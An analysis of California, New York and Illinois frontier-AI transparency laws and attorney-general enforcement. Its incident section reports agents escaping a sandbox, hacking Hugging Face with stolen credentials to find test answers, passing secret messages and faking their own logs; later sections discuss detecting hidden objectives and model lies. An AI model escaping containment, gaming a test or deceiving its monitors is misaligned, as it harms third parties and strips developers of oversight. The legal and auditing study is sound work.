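# Can state attorneys general enforce AI transparency laws? Expertise, investigations and penalties

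## The transparency laws and the officials who enforce them

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The three laws require these companies to publish documents on how they handle catastrophic risks, to follow those documents, and to report serious incidents to the state. None of the laws requires a company to get state approval before releasing a model. A fourth statute, California's AB 2013, requires developers to describe the data they used to train their systems. In each of the three states, the attorney general has the main responsibility for suing companies that break the safety law.

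Suppose a developer has published a frontier AI framework, the document in which it describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. In it, the company promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company then releases a model with a report that says the experts ran the test and found nothing alarming. A lawyer in the attorney general's office must decide whether that statement is true and whether the company kept its promise. The company's website has both documents, but not the test results, the emails about them or the experts' contract.

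### What an attorney general does

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect theirs. The office represents the state in court and can also investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf, for instance over false advertising or careless handling of personal data. These suits are civil cases, so the state seeks money or a court order rather than prison time, and it ordinarily has to show only that its account is more likely true than not.

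A case often starts with a complaint or a tip, which in the invented example might come from one of the outside experts. Lawyers in the office first look at what is public, then ask the company for records, either informally or with an investigative subpoena. This is an order to hand over documents or testify, and the office can issue it before it sues. When the lawyers have seen enough, they close the case, negotiate, or sue in state court. During a suit, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The suit ends in a judgment unless the parties settle first. In a settlement, the company typically pays money and promises to change some practice, often without admitting that it broke the law. If a judge signs the terms, a later breach violates a court order.

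Attorneys general choose which cases to bring, and that choice matters more than usual under the AI safety laws. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same rule, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation. A customer or rival who believes a developer lied about its safety tests can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue for the penalty.

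### What the four laws require

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first, and lawmakers in New York and Illinois borrowed much of its wording. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted bill in an online archive of AI laws, defines two groups of companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. AB 2013 applies much more widely.

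| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Companies covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California | Developers of generative AI systems open to Californians, whatever their revenue |
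| Documents required | Framework (large developers); transparency report for each new or substantially modified model (all); confidential summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years (large developers) | The same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly third-party audit (large developers) | Public summary of training data, with twelve required items |
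| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general | Nobody |
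| Who can sue | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only | No enforcer named; probably public and private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law |

Two versions of New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) are in circulation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it lacked "adequate specificity", and she had already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the whole original article and replaces it. According to *California's SB 53*, which the Future of Privacy Forum published before Hochul signed the bill, the original applied to companies that spent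 over $100 million on computing and prohibited the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The new article contains neither provision, so a guide that presents them as current law is out of date and probably gives the wrong penalties too.

The framework is the central document in all three safety laws. A large frontier developer must write it, publish it and comply with it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in Public.Law's copy, lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which the company would treat a model's capabilities as a catastrophic risk, the measures it takes at those thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. "Catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined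 as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

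Section 22757.12 lists the topics that a developer's framework must cover but sets no minimum standard of testing or protection, so each company decides what to promise. A developer may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company in the invented case could therefore drop outside testing and stay within the law, provided that it announced the change and stopped claiming to do the tests.

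California and New York require a developer's framework to cover the same ten topics, but the opening words of the requirement differ. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' frameworks identical, but a page of general principles might pass in California and fall short in New York. Illinois uses California's wording.

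Frontier developers, both large and small, must publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all of this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies commonly issue with a new model. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. All three also let companies black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if they describe the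 reason and keep the full text for five years.

Incident reporting covers less than the name suggests. The three laws share a definition of "critical safety incident" with four branches:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results;
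- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, the theft of a model's weights is not reportable by itself if nobody has yet been harmed. The reporting deadlines also differ. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. The 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police.

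Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty sections of all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model and ignored both duties would break the law without facing its penalties, so an attorney general who wanted to act would need another statute.

AB 2013 requires a developer to post documentation of its training data before it makes a generative AI system available to Californians, and again when it substantially modifies the system (*Civil Code section 3111*, Public.Law's copy). The duty covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with their sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected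 them. The section exempts systems that serve only security purposes, the operation of aircraft, or national defense. It has no threshold of computing power or revenue, so small developers have the same duty as the largest ones.

### Who receives the reports and who can sue

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three safety laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice. That is fair for what companies must publish, but enforcement varies much more, mainly in whether the official who can sue also sees the evidence.

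In California, one agency receives developers' reports and another enforces the law. Developers send incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The office must review the incident reports. It may pass them on to "appropriate state agencies", which could include the attorney general's office, but no provision in AGORA's copy of the act requires it to do so. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders will see only anonymized and aggregated information, published yearly from January 2027. A developer could therefore file a late or evasive report that the emergency office reads but the attorney general, the only official with power to sue, never learns about. Ordinary cooperation between the two offices could prevent this, but a legal requirement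 to cooperate would be safer.

Company employees are a separate source of information for California's attorney general. The act protects staff who work on safety risks when they report dangers or violations, and the attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of these reports each year from 2027. The office cannot write rules under the act. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update definitions such as "frontier model". In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

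New York gives more of the work to a regulator. The amended act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will receive incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, and it must "consider" sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. This instruction is firmer than California's but still leaves the choice to the office. The office can also make rules, including rules that require further reports or publications or require developers to submit their frameworks.

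The same office will run a register. From 1 January 2027, under the amended text, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its major owners and three contacts who must answer official inquiries. Developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model is transferred or the information changes materially, and they share the cost of administering the law. The register gives the state a list of the companies it oversees, which California's act does not provide.

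The act gives the department broad rulemaking power but much narrower enforcement power, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes its "rulemaking and enforcement authority" as "broad". Under the New York State Senate's text, after notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to register or leaves false information in its statement uncorrected, and it can collect unpaid fees. The attorney general has to bring a civil action over any other violation, such as a missing framework, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a broken promise in the framework. If a developer ignores a rule from the new office requiring extra documents, the case will apparently go to the attorney general, whose staff did not write the rule.

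Illinois comes closest to combining the two roles. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must send each incident report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and both must review it. The emergency agency keeps a register much like New York's, with the same daily penalty, but developers must renew their statements every year. The attorney general will also receive redacted audit reports once audits begin in 2028. Employees can report concerns through the attorney general's existing Workplace Rights Hotline.

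A future federal rule could change how all three states get information from developers. Each state's law lets a state agency designate federal reporting requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer that declares it will follow them then counts as complying with the state's. California's provision covers incident reporting and does not require the federal rule to include any report to California, so state officials could stop receiving incident reports directly while still being responsible for punishing failures to report. New York addresses this by requiring developers that follow the federal rule instead to send copies of their incident reports to the New York office at the same time. In Illinois, following the federal rule can satisfy the entire act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

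AB 2013 has no enforcement provision. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, finds it unclear which agency will enforce the law. The most likely route is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Perkins Coie, also a law firm, points to an analysis in which a legislative committee expected AB 2013 to be enforced this way. The UCL lets a plaintiff treat the breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, so a plaintiff could sue under it for a violation of AB 2013. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that this would allow private as well as public enforcement, if the private plaintiff can meet the UCL's requirement of harm. That might be hard, because people who read a vague data summary have seldom lost money as a result. The committee analysis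 is also only evidence of what lawmakers expected, and a court could disagree.

### Three parts of enforcement capacity

To enforce an AI transparency law, an attorney general needs the power to sue and also the ability to detect a violation, prove it, and impose a consequence that matters to the company.

Detection means learning that a violation has probably happened. Some violations are easy to detect. Anyone can check whether a developer has posted a framework or issued a transparency report with a new model, and a paralegal with a list of ten topics can see whether the framework leaves one out. But if the company in the invented case skipped the biological-weapons test, its website would look the same as if it had run the test. The attorney general would have to learn of the violation from an insider, an auditor or an incident report, or guess correctly.

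To prove a violation in court, an attorney general's office needs evidence that survives a challenge from the company's lawyers and engineers. A tip that the test never happened justifies an investigation but may not be enough to win. The office would have to obtain the test records and find someone able to interpret them. It would also have to answer the defense that the company made its statement reasonably and in good faith. The two sides could then argue over what counts as an adequate test, and the company's staff may be among the leading experts on that subject.

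The last ability depends on the company as much as on the state, because a consequence matters if the company would rather comply than risk it. The penalty sections of the three safety laws provide for monetary penalties, up to a fixed limit per violation. None mentions an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An attorney general who wanted a judge to make the company run the missing test would have to rely on other law or get the company to agree in a settlement.

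## What counts as a violation

SB 53's penalty section covers four kinds of conduct by a large frontier developer: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. An attorney general seeking a penalty must prove at least one of them. Other breaches of the act carry no penalty under this section. For example, a developer that skips the required annual review of its framework owes nothing unless it also broke a promise in the framework.

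### Missing and incomplete documents

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as passed by the California Legislature, requires large developers to produce frameworks, transparency reports and confidential summaries of internal risks. To prove a violation, the state must show that the duty to produce a document applied and that the document is missing or lacks something the act requires. The state does not have to show that the company meant to break the law or that anyone was harmed.

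Most of the evidence is public or already held by the state. A dated copy of the company's website shows whether a report was posted when the model came out, and the Office of Emergency Services knows which summaries it has received. It could be harder to establish how much computing power was used to train a model, because developers rarely publish that figure. The amount matters because a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations needs no transparency report.

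It is harder to judge whether a document is "compliant". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company could probably comply on outside testing by promising in its framework to use it whenever the company thinks it useful. The company also has some control over when a transparency report is due. Its framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and no report is due when it releases a model only to its own staff, because that does not count as deployment. The company sends the state summaries of internal risks every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that it chooses. These cover "any assessment" the company has made, which seems to mean that a company without an assessment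 has nothing to send.

Redactions add to the difficulty. The act does not authorize state officials to review redacted passages, as the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, pointed out when the governor signed the bill. The attorney general would have to use general investigative powers to read them.

In a letter reproduced in the committee analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalize it. The final act contains no such period, and it does not limit document violations to material ones. But the penalty must depend on the severity of the violation, so a court could impose a token penalty on a company that forgot to list the languages its model supports.

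### False statements and the good-faith exemption

SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it has implemented and complied with its framework. The state must prove what the company said, that it was false or misleading, and that the error was material. The act does not define "materially", but in other areas of law a false statement is usually material if it could influence a reasonable person's decision. The prohibition also covers statements outside the required documents, so an interview or a social media post could violate it.

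Take the developer that claimed outside experts had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons. If the test never took place, the experts' contract and invoices and the emails about the test should prove the claim false. If the experts tested an earlier, weaker version of the model, the claim might be literally true but still misleading.

A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The state can therefore defeat the exemption by disproving either condition. Suppose the employee who wrote the report sincerely believed that the experts had finished, but the experts had written to her team the week before to say that they had not started. She acted in good faith, but the statement may not have been reasonable. The state does not have to prove an intention to deceive. The act does not specify who must prove the exemption.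 Courts usually expect the party claiming an exemption to prove it, but a careful attorney general would collect evidence on both conditions before suing.

The exemption gives little protection to a false claim about a plain fact, such as whether a test happened. But a claim that a model poses a low risk is a judgment, and a company with test results and a memorandum from its own scientists will often be able to call that judgment reasonable, even if outside scientists disagree. The legislature added the exemption in a late round of amendments, which the Assembly committee attributes to concerns from the bill's opponents.

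### Unreported incidents

To penalize a company for not reporting an incident, the state must prove that an event met the definition of a critical safety incident, that the company discovered it, and that 15 days passed without a report. The best evidence would be the company's own system logs, incident tickets, and messages that show what the staff knew and when.

The company is the first to decide whether an event meets the definition. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published to comply with SB 53, staff first decide whether an event is an AI safety incident, then how severe it is, and later whether any law requires a report. Making the wrong decision in good faith is no defense, because the good-faith exemption covers only statements. But a decision not to report creates no record outside the company. Members of the public may also report incidents, although the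 Office of Emergency Services does not have to review those reports.

The definition was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. The public broadcaster KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it happened. OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was a service for fetching software packages. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to enter Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers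 to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the definition's four branches support him:

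- **Model weights.** The agents broke into another company's servers, and nobody has reported the death or injury that this branch requires.
- **Catastrophic harm.** The agents' conduct was of the right kind, since the act lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control. The scale was wrong, because nobody has reported harm near the act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.
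- **Loss of control.** OpenAI did lose control, but this branch covers only a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury".

The deception branch is less clear, because it requires no injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around that company's controls or monitoring. The deception must take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exclusion for evaluations appears only in this branch, and it covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Press accounts describe the exclusion more broadly. KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside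 an evaluation.

Some facts also support the contrary reading. The agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Faking logs is a fairly plain example of deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. METR published its report in late August, after Snow gave his opinion. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not address the law's deception provision.

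OpenAI could respond that a hacking test with the safety filters off invites a model to evade controls, so the exclusion applies after all. It could also argue that agents looking for test answers did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. The act does not specify how much greater a risk must be to count as "materially increased". A court would have to weigh these arguments against the act's requirement that courts construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. On the facts reported so far, the case for a duty to report is respectable but far from certain, and an attorney general would take a real risk in suing on it.

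Even if the attack was not a reportable incident, it could be evidence of another violation. OpenAI says in its framework that it continuously monitors the environments of its frontier models and tightly manages access to them. Mission Local reports that the company has acknowledged noticing irregular activity by its agents in May. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation into the hack, could ask whether OpenAI monitored its systems as promised. OpenAI might reply that the framework's risk processes apply to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

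### How the definition became so narrow

California lawmakers considered a broader definition in 2025. The July draft of SB 53 would have required companies to report the theft or unauthorized modification of model weights if it could lead to safety risks, the San Francisco Public Press found. An amendment on 5 September limited the duty to cases of injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the outlet that theft alone is dangerous because someone with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. A report made only after an injury may come too late to prevent others.

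The act's chapter protecting employees who report dangers retains some broader wording. Its separate definition of a critical safety incident also covers the theft of weights if it results in damage to property. This definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it does not extend the company's duty to report.

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, a company had to report an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The scenarios included a model acting without a user's request, a model escaping, and a loss of human control. A spokesperson for the state senator who wrote the bill told the San Francisco Public Press that the definition could cover "events that haven't yet led to harm". The attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified. But the 2026 amendments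 replaced that definition with California's four branches. When the New York law takes effect in January 2027, companies will have less time to report than in California, but a similar attack could also fall outside New York's reporting duty.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

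On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity rules for the whole development process. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but would leave other gaps. OpenAI would still not have to report the theft of its own weights if no one was injured, or an agent that damaged another company's systems without compromising confidential information. A duty to monitor is also of limited use to an attorney general unless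 the company must report what it finds.

The proposal might also help OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the costs would fall most heavily on smaller developers and could give established companies a protective "moat" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He added that the safeguards might still be necessary. His concern would be weaker if lawmakers applied the new duties only to companies above the existing $500 million revenue threshold.

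The legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 since. Press reports from September still describe the original duties and penalties, and OpenAI made its request only ten days before the legislature's 31 August deadline for passing bills. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the act's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The Department of Technology has no instruction to review what counts as an incident, so lawmakers would have to do that themselves.

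### Breaking one's own framework

A developer also violates SB 53 if it fails to comply with its own framework. The state must prove that the framework contained a particular commitment, that the commitment applied to the model or event, and that the developer did not keep it. A breach counts even if it is immaterial or an honest mistake, although either fact could reduce the penalty. To prove a breach, the attorney general would need the version of the framework in force at the time and internal records of what the developer did.

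Because the developer writes the framework, it decides how easily anyone can prove a breach. The state can much more easily prove that a company broke a promise to have two outside laboratories test every model before release than a promise to do appropriate testing. Companies that make specific promises therefore face greater legal risk under SB 53, which is a serious weakness in the law's design. One counterargument is that a vague framework invites public criticism, and that the major developers had published detailed safety policies before the law required them to. But those policies did not then expose them to a penalty under SB 53.

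A company also has 30 days to publish a change to its framework. The wording seems to allow it to change a rule on Monday, release a model under the new rule on Tuesday, and publish the change weeks later. An investigator would then need internal records to establish when the company made the change.

The first public dispute over a framework arose within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating triggered special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated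 California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its wording was "ambiguous" but said that it required the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability.

The evidence the attorney general would need depends on whose reading is right. On the Midas Project's reading, the state would have to show only that the model had a high rating and that the safeguards were missing. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure. The company relied on substitute tests and its internal experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

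Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of failing either to follow its plan or to update it before the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge might treat a framework the same way, but the act does not require this. Good faith would not exempt OpenAI from complying with the framework, but it could matter for a separate claim about the company's public assurance that the model had completed "our full testing and governance process". The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

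In September 2026, the Midas Project made a broader allegation: OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May and had designated it as its framework under the act. The document covers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers in every category. It had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

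OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and it said the newer document explains how those practices align with regulations. But SB 53 requires the company to comply with the framework it adopted under the act, whatever other policies it follows. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework also contains no assessment of loss of control, the risk that the Hugging Face attack had made prominent.

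Still, the framework's language on tiers is softer than Forlini's summary suggests. OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It lists no separate tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". This wording could defeat a claim that OpenAI had to give Astra a tier in all four categories. The claim that it had to assess loss of control in some form is better supported, because the company states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from that risk.

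The duty to summarize risk assessments in each transparency report further strengthens the allegation. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control but left the assessment out of its report, the state could allege that the report did not comply. If it made no such assessment, the state could allege that OpenAI broke its framework. OpenAI could best respond that its published evaluations covered the same risk under other headings.

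An investigator could start with OpenAI's file on Astra. OpenAI says in the framework that it documents why it considers its models' systemic risks acceptable, so the file should show whether anyone at the company assessed loss of control before the release, and what they concluded.

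## Whether a regulator can check what developers publish

An attorney general's office has to decide which published claims to question before it has seen any of a company's internal files. It can check some claims by reading the company's website, but others require testing the released model or seeing company records. A few may be impossible to check with any existing method. The claims in this table are invented, but a framework or transparency report could contain any of them.

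| How to check the claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public page | Our framework covers all ten topics in the statute | A comparison of the framework with the statute |
| Test the released model | The model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent | Repeated attempts to get the instructions |
| Examine internal records | Outside experts tested the model before release | The experts' contract, results and emails |
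| Perhaps impossible at present | The model has no hidden goals | No accepted test exists |

A careful reader can find conflicts between documents as well as gaps in them. For example, the Midas Project built its September complaint about OpenAI by comparing the risk tiers the company had promised with the reports it had published. But a reader cannot tell from the documents alone whether a statement about a test is true.

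A state could test a released model by buying access like any other customer. If a chemist working for the state gets usable instructions for a nerve agent, the developer's claim that the model refuses such requests is false. A failed attempt would prove much less, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded. The developer can also change a model or its filters after release, so a test in June may not show how the model behaved in March.

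Most promises in a framework are about what the company's staff will do, such as hiring outside testers, guarding the model's weights or getting a manager's approval before a release. The evidence of whether they did it is in contracts, logs and emails, not in the model's answers. A lawyer can read most of these records without training in machine learning, so many cases under SB 53 would need less technical expertise than one might expect. The state would need an expert once the two sides disputed whether a test was good enough.

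A claim that a model has no hidden goals is the hardest to check, but a company that published one would still take a legal risk. Even if the state could not prove that the model had a hidden goal, it could argue that the claim was misleading because no existing test supports such certainty. No court has considered that argument. A cautious company would instead write that its tests had found no evidence of hidden goals, which a regulator could check against the company's records.

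### What testers can learn at each level of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability that a language model gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers that each layer computes. An auditor may also get company documents, training data and logs, with or without access to the model's internals.

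Auditors with deeper access to a model can find things that they would miss by only questioning it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team limited to questioning the model did not find.

Goyal and colleagues studied how much access an auditor needs and whether more data or computing power can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied each probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries allowed and the probe's size, and ran every combination 64 times.

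In one task, the probes estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for it. Access to more of a model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries had a similar effect when the probes were reasonably large. This makes sense because a fairness gap is calculated from a model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs.

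Another task is closer to what a suspicious regulator faces. A developer receives a query but returns the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible, and the probe has to detect the switch. Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to all the hidden layers added about another 0.11. A state that lets a company run the tests and send back the answers would have little chance of detecting this kind of cheating from the answers alone.

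The last task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the model had been instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. Probes trained on 3,000 exchanges without access to the model's internals scored 0.90 on average. Probes with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 exchanges and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Access to more layers barely improved the scores.

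These scores fell sharply on other kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned quirks of the original examples.

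The study is a limited guide for regulators. Two of the tasks used tiny models and synthetic data, and the third used lies from a benchmark rather than a frontier model's behavior in real use. Many of the charts show the best of 64 runs, which an auditor with one attempt might not match, although a better auditing method could also do better with the same resources. The researchers did not test how useful company documents or logs are, and an attorney general would rely on those most. Still, the results are evidence against any law that grants auditors "access" without specifying how much, because the right amount depends on the claim being checked. A lie detector that works on one kind of deception would also be weak evidence in court about another kind.

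### The argument against behavioral tests

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a more general argument. It has four premises:

1. AI laws increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not slip out of human control and has only limited capacity to cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers supply this evidence mainly through behavioral tests, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful conduct.
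3. A model that hides a dangerous property during a test leaves the same record as a model that does not have the property.
4. Methods that examine a model's internals might tell the two apart, but these methods are immature, and outside verifiers lack the access to use them.

Seth and Sankarapu conclude that many safety claims are "fragile", meaning the evidence does not support them even if they are true.

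The premise about what laws require is weak for SB 53. The act requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then follow that description, so a company can comply without proving that its model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can satisfy a statute with documents alone, and say their question is what an independent verifier could confirm. SB 53 also has its own civil penalties, so they go too far when they describe it as a law without "teeth" and write that it dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, its vetoed predecessor.

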